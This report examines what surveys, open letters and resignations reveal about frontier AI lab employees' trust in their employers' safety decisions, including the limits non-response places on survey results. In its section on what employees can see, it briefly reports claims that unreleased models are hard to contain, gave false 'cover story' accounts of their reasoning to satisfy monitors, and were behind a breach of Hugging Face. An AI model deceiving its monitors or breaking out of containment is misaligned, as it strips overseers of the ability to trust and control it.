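# What surveys, letters and resignations show about AI lab employees' trust in safety decisions

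## What it means for employees to trust a lab's safety decisions

Frontier AI labs train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each must repeatedly decide whether to train a stronger model, how to test it, whether its staff may use it, when to release it, and how much money and computing power to spend on safeguards. The labs make these safety decisions largely by themselves. Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to publish how they assess severe risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is one response to both. But the company that wrote the standard is still the first to judge whether a model meets it.

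People who work at a lab see its safety decisions up close. Since 2024, some have signed open letters, resigned publicly or talked to reporters about their doubts. It is not known how many of their colleagues share those doubts. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a representative survey asking employees across the labs whether they trust their employers' safety decisions. The nearest attempts are a poll of "AI workers" by a firm called Movchan Agency and a questionnaire for staff of six labs from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the poll in October, and AIWI has promised a report.

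### Who decides

OpenAI has published in some detail how it decides whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, staff test a model for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, chiefly in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, then makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The group has no veto, and OpenAI states that it cannot "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair.

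OpenAI's board sits above the CEO and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. Zico Kolter chairs it, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is joining. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the advisory group. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, so the arrangement may change. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final say to its CEO together with a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.

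Written rules leave the executives who make safety decisions a lot of discretion. OpenAI calls its finding on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold "a holistic judgment". It also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Whether a case meets those conditions is a matter of opinion, and a handful of executives decide, so an employee who trusts the decision is mostly trusting them.

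### What employees can see

Employees see a model much earlier than the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The public sees the model only in the last stage, together with documents that OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize. Models can cause harm before release, as in July 2026, when unreleased models were behind the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who say that internal models are far stronger than the public ones, are hard to contain in tests, and in some cases give false "cover story" accounts of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors, but people without access to those models can't check these claims.

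OpenAI's employees may also request summaries of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive material, so they can compare what the advisers recommended with what the CEO did. Outsiders may be unable to establish even simple organizational facts. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the month before; OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Someone who worked alongside the team can probably tell how much of its work survived, but a reader of the two statements cannot.

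The main reason to think employees' confidence is informative is that people close to the technology are well placed to notice new risks, as Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of machine learning researchers. OpenAI relies on the same idea when it lists "employee escalation" among the ways it detects safety incidents. An employee's overall confidence also sums up many small observations, such as whether managers cut a test short or whether an objection ever changed a launch date. A lab would have good reasons to keep most of these details secret, but it could publish employees' average confidence without revealing any of them.

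But being close to the work can also distort employees' judgment. Most see mainly their own team's work, and many hold equity, which gains value when the company does well. Researchers can also choose employers that share their values, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a lab's staff probably start out more trusting than equally informed outsiders would be. A high level of trust at a single moment therefore proves little. A fall in trust over time would be harder to explain away, as would a gap in trust between the people who test models and the people who sell them.

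### Three objects of trust

Reports about "distrust" inside the labs tend to run together three attitudes with different objects:

- Trust in leaders' decisions: the belief that the people in charge will choose well when safety conflicts with revenue or speed.
- Trust in speaking up: the belief that an employee can raise a concern without punishment, and that somebody will act on it.
- Belief that the technology can be made safe: the expectation that some developer, however well run, could keep the models under control.

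Mills reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest internal models, that researchers lack technical means of controlling them, and that staff fear executives will put profit first. Here Mills mixes doubts about technical ability with doubts about executives' motives, though an employee could have either doubt without the other.

Accounts of a single resignation can differ in the same way. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributed the departure to concern about the technology, specifically that AI could cause human extinction. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described Coxon as attacking the company's safety practices. Both accounts can be true, but a reader who wants to count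 distrust of Anthropic's leaders needs to know which concern was behind the resignation. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 departure from OpenAI is easier to classify as distrust of leaders' decisions, because *OpenAI exodus*, a compilation of departures from the company, quotes the reason as "losing confidence that [OpenAI] would behave responsibly" around the arrival of AGI (AI that matches human abilities in general).

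An employee can hold one of these attitudes and lack another. According to Mills, Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote on X in September 2026 that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The lead also doubted that anyone at the company could keep up with the technology at its current pace. Yet the lead seems to have felt free to speak, having posted this publicly while in the job and quoted an essay by the CEO, Dario Amodei, in support.

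Trust in speaking up includes both feeling safe raising a concern and expecting the lab to act on it. An employee may have the first without the second, and a formal channel guarantees neither. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to come forward with good-faith AI safety concerns that ordinary discussion has failed to address. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026. The employees say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is true, the one colleagues believe will affect how they think about using the channel.

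The remedy depends on which kind of trust is missing. Replacing executives or strengthening the board might restore trust in decisions, and legal protection might restore trust in speaking up. Neither would help an employee who thinks no one knows how to control the next model, because that problem requires a technical advance or a halt. Mills found that some insiders think the control problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models entirely.

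### Safety culture and safety climate

Older industries have studied similar attitudes for decades, partly under the name "safety culture". The term means the values and habits shared across an organization, including by its leaders, that determine how it treats safety when safety conflicts with other goals. It came out of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, when a Soviet reactor exploded during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its report on the accident later that year. In 1991 the group defined it, roughly, as the characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals that give nuclear safety overriding priority. The group had first blamed the accident mostly on the reactor's operators, but in 1992 it gave more weight to the reactor's design and to failings among designers,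 managers and regulators.

Safety climate, a narrower concept that is easier to measure, means employees' shared perceptions of how much safety counts at a given time. In 1980 the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar published a study of workers in 20 factories, based on a 40-item questionnaire. Workers in the same factory largely agreed with one another, so Zohar could describe their perceptions as a climate rather than just individual moods. Inspectors also tended to judge safety programs more effective in factories with better scores. Workers' perceptions of management's attitude to safety were one of the two factors that mattered most to the score.

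A survey of a lab's employees would measure climate, and would be evidence about culture only if the results held steady over the years or under pressure. It would also need to report how much employees agree. If a lab's safety researchers all distrust its decisions and its sales staff all trust them, the company average describes neither group.

Zohar's approach carries over well to trust in leaders and trust in speaking up, but it fits the third attitude badly. A refinery worker who complains about management seldom doubts that a competent company could run a refinery, so there is little reason for refinery questionnaires to cover this. At an AI lab the doubt is reasonable, and employees could fear the product even if the lab's safety climate is excellent. OpenAI calls for structured, evidence-based safety arguments before training runs continue in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI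 training* (September 2026), but concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unforeseen complexity.

### Four kinds of evidence and who is missing from each

Without a representative survey, judgments about employees' trust rely on partial surveys, open letters, resignations and press accounts. Each is distorted by a selection effect, because the people who speak differ from those who do not.

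| Evidence | Who speaks | Who is missing | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Employees who get the questionnaire, have time for it and believe in its anonymity | People who fear that an answer could identify them; people with no strong view | Either direction, depending on who runs the survey |
| Open letters | Employees who agree with the text and will accept the risk of signing | Colleagues who agree but will not sign; everyone who disagrees | Too low as a count of the worried; no measure of the rest |
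| Resignations | People who can afford to leave and choose to explain why | Doubters who stay; leavers who keep quiet | Too few cases, with stronger views than usual |
| Press accounts | Current and former staff whom reporters can reach and who want to talk | Contented staff; worried staff who fear a leak inquiry | Toward distrust |

Of the four, only a survey can yield a percentage, and the percentage means little without a response rate, the share of invited people who answered. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences, and 524 of them, or 17%, completed at least part of the questionnaire. At a lab with 1,000 employees, the same rate would yield 170 responses. If 60% of those expressed distrust, the true share in the company could be anywhere between 10% and 93%, depending on the views of the 830 who didn't answer. Who runs the survey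 also affects the results. A lab can reach all of its staff, but a nervous employee has reason to give the employer a flattering answer. An advocacy group removes some of that fear but probably draws more replies from people who already share its concerns.

Letters are also ambiguous, because signing one endorses a demand that may have little to do with trust in the signer's own employer. Curi counts more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google who signed the 2026 "pacing the frontier" petition. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, had written an essay on the same theme, so an Anthropic employee could have signed because they agreed with him. Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe the 2024 "right to warn" letter, in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient, so that letter bears on whether employees trust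 that they can speak up safely.

Employees give up much more by resigning than by signing a letter, so a resignation is stronger evidence that a concern is sincere but weaker evidence of how many colleagues share it. Coxon left two months before any equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Kokotajlo gave up equity worth 85% of the family's net worth to avoid signing a promise not to criticize OpenAI. According to Bullock and Arnold, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign such promises or lose vested equity, until the practice became public in May 2024 and the company said it would not enforce them. Some people who left before then may have kept quiet for that reason.

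People who strongly object to a kind of work do not always resign over it. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organization took up such work. The answers were hypothetical, and actual resignations would probably be fewer. If the most distrustful employees do quit, a later survey of the remaining staff will show higher trust even though nobody has changed their mind.

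Press accounts describe what employees are worried about, which the other kinds of evidence mostly don't, but they are a poor guide to how many employees share those worries. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the companies, while the two labs employ thousands. "Many employees" in such an article might mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Journalists also look for conflict, and an engineer who thinks the release process works well has little reason to contact them.

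The four kinds of evidence also cannot simply be added together. One worried researcher can appear in the record four times by answering a survey, signing a letter, talking to a reporter and then resigning, while a colleague who keeps the same worry private does not appear at all.

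## Surveys that have tried to reach people who build AI

Two surveys come closest to measuring lab employees' trust. AIWI's survey has a clearly defined population but no published results. Movchan Agency published results, including a headline figure of 82%, but it is unclear whose opinions they reflect. Most other surveys either leave out the bulk of lab employees or ask them about something else, usually how capable a model is.

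### Surveys about staying silent

AIWI developed its survey with Coventry University in England, whose ethics board approved its structure and questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The core questions take about five minutes and an optional extension about ten, and respondents can also book an interview. AIWI asks whether employees know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and what channels exist for disclosing them. These questions mostly concern trust in speaking up, so the results could miss distrust of leaders' decisions.

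To protect respondents, AIWI promises not to record IP addresses or use cookies, and it tells staff on a work device or an insecure network to switch to another. Every question is optional, even the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI stores any contact details separately from the answers.

This anonymity makes it harder to know that the answers come from lab employees. AIWI says its recruitment routes give a first indication of where a respondent works. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire, includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and removes contradictory responses that suggest bad faith. These checks would probably catch a prankster, but they would be less effective against a former employee with a grudge, who could also answer the insider questions. They also seem to conflict with the invitation, which promises "no metadata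 collection" near the top but further down describes monitoring "metadata on survey completion". AIWI may mean only that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but a nervous employee who notices the discrepancy might well decide not to respond.

AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies. This removes one motive for slanting answers, because respondents can't help or hurt an employer by doing so, but it also makes the results less useful. If distrust is concentrated at one lab, a combined figure for all six will hide it, and that lab's board will have no particular reason to act. Since respondents may leave out their employer, AIWI might not be able to produce reliable company figures anyway.

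The sponsor, AIWI, also has a stake in the subject, since it campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One of its partners is a Coventry academic, Dimitrios Kafteranis, and a doctoral project at Coventry University is looking for better ways to protect AI whistleblowers. This probably affects who replies, but it is no reason to think that AIWI would distort the results. As of early December 2026, AIWI appears not to have published any findings or the number of responses.

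Mousicos reported on a survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. In the survey, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting, the process by which employees come to own their shares over time. Nearly a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do, and 72% said they would personally support a pause on AI capabilities.

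The agency calls these AI workers "the people building AI", which could describe a researcher who trains frontier models or a developer who adds a chatbot to a bank's website. It is unclear how many people answered, how the agency found them and whether any worked at a frontier lab. Their answers about equity don't show whether they did, since many ordinary startups also pay staff partly in shares.

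The question was also broader than the headline, because it covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, and staying silent once was enough to count. The 82% would therefore include an engineer who once let an inflated sales claim pass as well as someone who kept quiet about a failed containment test. The wording suggests that only people who had stayed silent gave reasons. If so, fear of blacklisting and fear of losing equity each applied to about a third of everyone surveyed.

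A marketing agency benefits when a startling figure gets its name into the press, whether or not the figure is sound. Its poll can support the modest claim that some people who work with AI say they have held back, citing their careers and equity as reasons. It can't show what share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff keep quiet. The poll is also a decent source of questions for a better survey, because fears about blacklisting and vesting are specific enough for a lab to ask about.

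*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes surveying lab employees on whether they would publicly sign some version of a conditional pledge to stop work together. Willingness to join a stoppage is a much tougher test of concern than having once kept quiet in a meeting. But the survey would also be the first step in organizing the stoppage, so employees who oppose one would have little reason to answer.

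### Interviews and expert panels

The US State Department commissioned a study of national security risks from advanced AI, which Gladstone AI published in March 2024. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), an article in TIME, reported that the researchers had spoken with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person said a lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain an AGI, even though the lab thought it might build one soon. According to Gladstone, many technical staff privately thought their labs' security was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing the technology. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices thought the lab was gaming its safety tests.

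Gladstone relied on interviews rather than a survey. Its CEO, Jeremie Harris, told TIME that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organizations would avoid catastrophe, so the interviews were skewed toward people with those doubts. Many of the people who shared concerns were weighing whether they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public. Harris added that those who follow the risks most closely are often the most worried, but interviews gathered this way can't test whether that is true. Gladstone also withheld the names of speakers and their labs, so a reader can't tell whether two complaints concern the same company.

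The interviews do provide detail. On a five-point scale, the worry about containment would have been recorded as another low score, and readers who saw only the average could not have told what the worry was.

A year earlier, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, had run a conventional survey that included lab staff. For *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from labs, academia and civil society to rate 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, and 51 (55%) replied. Agreement was very high, with 98% saying, for example, that labs should assess a model's risks before deploying it. The researchers picked people for their expertise and availability, so the results describe a hand-chosen group. Of the respondents who agreed to be named, eleven gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI.

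The survey provides little evidence about trust, because every statement was about what labs should do. A respondent could strongly agree that labs should commission outside audits while believing that their own lab never would. People from labs agreed more strongly on average than academics, scoring 1.54 compared with 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. This could reflect confidence that labs would meet the standards, or frustration that they hadn't. Asking whether the respondent's own lab followed each practice would have distinguished these explanations.

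The statement that labs should treat internal deployment much like external deployment, including a risk assessment beforehand, ranked 45th of the 50 by average agreement, though its score was still positive. That result reads differently now because unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face breach three years later.

Surveys of AI researchers in general reach far more people, but few of them can see a lab's decisions. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts finds respondents for its expert surveys through the venues where they publish (six venues in 2023, up from two before), so the surveys leave out engineers, security staff and managers who don't publish research. The answers also depend heavily on the question. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing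 or stopping frontier development. But RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted nearly 4,000 researchers' stated concerns by topic and found that most were about everyday problems with how people use AI. Malicious use, at 10.6%, was among the most common. The same researcher could name fraud as a concern and also favor a slowdown, and neither answer would show whether they trust their employer.

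### When a lab polls its own staff

Anthropic surveys its own staff when it judges how dangerous a model is. A system card is the document in which a lab describes a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 lists an "internal model use survey" among the tests, and its card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists one too. By February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, the survey had become the main evidence for a safety decision.

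Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, because that ability might speed up AI progress dangerously. Its models had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of the survey. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations.

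The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether sixteen people each put the chance at an alarming 45% or a reassuring 1%.

Eleven people chose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was fifteen. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

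METR saw no sign that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone. But the procedure was lopsided, because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. An employee may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a direct message than to select it on a form. And if any of the other eleven had misread the question in a way that made their answers imply a lower risk, the follow-ups would have missed it.

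The wording may have pushed answers the same way. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, one of its higher AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was a main input for ruling that level in or out, and the crucial question came under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure".

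METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this conclusion on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would likely have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It recommended that the survey use a larger sample and neutral wording, and either offer an answer below 1% or let respondents give any percentage. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but allowed it without redactions.

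Anthropic was using its employees more like a panel of expert judges than a sample of its workforce. Sixteen answers would be far too few to measure opinion across a company of thousands, but a small panel can be right if its members know the subject and judge independently. METR doubts that the employees know this subject well enough, because in its experience people are poor at estimating how AI affects their own work. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains.

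Anthropic included another internal survey in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. One of the 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. The card also reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that this figure is unclear. It could mean that the model was as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, or something much weaker. For a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cited METR's outside testing to support its own view that the model remained well below its human researchers, which gives outsiders evidence besides staff opinion.

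When a lab uses these surveys as a safety test for its models, the quality of the test depends partly on whether employees trust that they can speak up. An employee who expects an alarming answer to annoy colleagues or delay a launch has a reason to soften it. If employees do soften their answers, the people deciding on the launch will see a lower risk than their staff perceive.

Anthropic has also published research on how 132 of its engineers and researchers, recruited through internal channels and direct outreach, use AI at work. Some were frank about their unease, including one who expected AI eventually to "make me and many others irrelevant". But in its *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire on the same subject, Anthropic first asks respondents for their name, then for their team, when they joined and how many people report to them. That may be fine for a study of work habits, but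 few people would criticize the CEO on such a form. Deleting the name would not help much, because a team and a start date are enough to identify many employees.

xAI has a written plan to survey its staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no other lab's safety framework that mentioned employee surveys. The plan, however, is to ask employees for their views and projections about AI progress, such as capability gains and benchmark results. No frontier lab appears to have published a survey of whether its employees trust its safety decisions, and none seems to have leaked.

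### How much non-response can hide

Suppose that a lab did run such a survey, sent it to every employee and published the result. A short formula gives the range within which the true share of distrustful employees must lie. Call the share who reply r, and the share of those replies that express distrust p. The distrustful people who replied then make up rp of the whole staff. The people who didn't reply make up 1 − r. If q is the unknown share of them who distrust the lab's leaders, then

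true share = rp + (1 − r)q.

Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies between rp and rp + 1 − r. These limits differ by 1 − r, the share who did not reply, whatever the replies are. The table shows the limits when 60% of replies express distrust.

| Response rate | Lowest possible share who distrust | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 88% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% |
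| 70% | 42% | 72% |
| 85% | 51% | 66% |
| 95% | 57% | 62% |

With a 30% response rate, the result could mean that a small minority of employees distrusts the leaders or that nearly all of them do. With an 85% response rate, it proves that a majority does. A majority is certain only when the response rate multiplied by the share of replies expressing distrust is above one half. If 60% of replies express distrust, the response rate must be above 83%; if 80% do, about 63% is enough. When fewer than half of the staff reply, even unanimous distrust among those who do can't prove that most employees distrust the leaders.

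The same arithmetic applies to favorable results. If a lab announced that 80% of respondents trusted its safety decisions, but only half of its staff had replied, as many as 60% of all employees could distrust those decisions.

Nonresponse matters less when answers are nearly unanimous. About 50 of the 51 people who answered Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, 54% of those invited would still have agreed.

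These limits cover the most extreme cases in both directions. A lab could narrow them if it had some way of learning about the people who didn't reply. For example, it might have good reason to think that between 30% and 80% of them were distrustful. If 60% of those who replied were distrustful, the true share would then be between 39% and 74% at a response rate of 30%, and between about 56% and 63% at a response rate of 85%.

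Optional questions like AIWI's lower the effective response rate further. If 30% of staff open a questionnaire and four-fifths of them answer the question about trust, r for that question is 24%, and the limits for 60% distrust widen to 14% and 90%. An open invitation can widen them even more, because the response rate has to be calculated from everyone who was eligible. If, hypothetically, 500 of 20,000 eligible employees answered and 60% of them reported distrust, the limits would be 1.5% and 99%. Such a survey could still show which barriers people run into, but not how common they are.

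The formula also assumes that people answer honestly. In a survey run by the employer, staff have more reason to hide distrust than to invent it, so the lower limit is fairly reliable, but the true share may be above the upper limit. An anonymous survey open to anyone with the link could also overstate distrust among current employees, because outsiders or angry former employees could answer it.

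## Open letters signed by lab employees, 2023 to 2026

Employees of frontier labs have signed three prominent open letters since 2023. In the first they demanded the return of a fired CEO, in the second they asked for protection for people who warn about risks, and in the latest they asked for tools to slow AI development. Only the second letter, which had 13 signers, bears directly on whether employees trust their labs.

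### The 2023 letter for Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the CEO, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The first version to leak had 505 names, and a later one had 702. Eventually, 737 of about 770 employees reportedly signed, or about 96%.

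So few people are missing that non-response hardly matters. The signatures are harder to interpret because employees risked little by signing and more by refusing. Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal could have collapsed without Altman. Business Insider reported the following month that colleagues had phoned one another late on Sunday night, urging people to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, later said that staff were afraid to oppose him because they had seen retaliation before. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted for the firing.

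The signers were also not judging a safety decision. The board had given no safety reason for firing Altman, and Emmett Shear, interim CEO for a few days, said publicly that the board had not fired him over any specific disagreement about safety. An employee could have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board's clumsiness or worry about their savings, and still have had doubts about how OpenAI tested its models.

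The few employees who did not sign may be more informative. By late September 2024, at least 19 of the 68 employees missing from the 702-name version (28%) had left OpenAI, compared with about 5% of the first 505 signers. Eleven of the 19 had worked on or close to the Superalignment team, OpenAI's group for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. But a missing name is an unreliable sign of support for the board. The signing document crashed under the load, some people were probably away that weekend, and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, never signed but publicly called on the board to resign.

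Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. OpenAI's board can overrule the CEO on a release, and its current members know that almost all the staff once sided with the CEO. The letter may therefore matter less as evidence of employees' trust in safety decisions than for its possible effect on later ones.

### The "right to warn" letter of June 2024

Thirteen current and former employees signed the "right to warn" letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Eight had already left their company. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name, and said at the time that signing did not reflect any complaint about past or present employers.

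Thirteen signatures are too few to show how common the concern was. The anonymity is better evidence, though it involves only four people. The signers argued that employees had reason to fear speaking up, and the four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Three of the named signers, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, had been at OpenAI during the fight over Altman, and none of them was among the 702 people who signed the earlier letter.

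The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which the labs and lawmakers have since met unevenly:

- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity. Labs have come closest to meeting this demand. OpenAI had said shortly before the letter that it would not enforce its old non-disparagement agreements, and Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce its own against people who raised safety concerns.
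- Employees and former employees should have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers provide an anonymous internal channel, but only for employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents. It does not require an independent body.
- Companies should support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets. OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns, though a policy can't establish whether staff feel free to use it, and three researchers whom it dismissed in October 2026 have since written an open letter of their own.
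- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. No frontier lab appears to have accepted this. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and within the company, which is much narrower than a right to go to a newspaper.

### What the signers of Pacing the Frontier asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest letter about AI risk from lab employees, appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signers ask the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and political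 tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many signers. He said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one later, with a third party to support it. The signers do not specify the tools. According to Nolan, labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

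The statement had 1,134 signatures on launch day, according to Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported 1,293 by the morning of July 30, and the blogger Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by August 2. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. About 86% of the 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day, so the organizers must have gathered many of the names before publication. Growth may have slowed afterwards because they had already reached most of the people willing to sign, or just because attention had moved on.

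It is unclear how thoroughly the organizers checked identities. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) refers to "verified signatories" without describing the check. An OpenAI employee listed as "Roon" says they signed with their real name and the organizers preferred the pseudonym. The word "employees" is also slightly imprecise, because the list includes a consultant to Anthropic and an official of the OpenAI Foundation.

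The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, on the evening of July 28. It has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. At about the same time, Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, compared slightly higher counts with the headcounts on LinkedIn:

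| Company | Signers | LinkedIn headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which could pick up stray mentions in comments, and LinkedIn's figures depend on what people put in their profiles. Google's percentage is less reliable still, because it divides signers from the whole company, including its cloud business, by DeepMind's headcount alone. If that headcount is right, DeepMind's own share must be lower than 1.9%. A figure of 394 OpenAI signers has also circulated without a clear source, but it would raise OpenAI's share only to 3.8%.

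thezvi thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known names signed. The list does have a recruiter, an account executive and several sales staff on it, so it was not confined to researchers. But nobody has published how many people the organizers approached at each company. Without that number, a low share could mean either that few employees agreed or that few were asked.

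### Why a signature was not a vote against management

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders signed the statement. OpenAI's signers included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies then endorsed the statement. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement across the field", and OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

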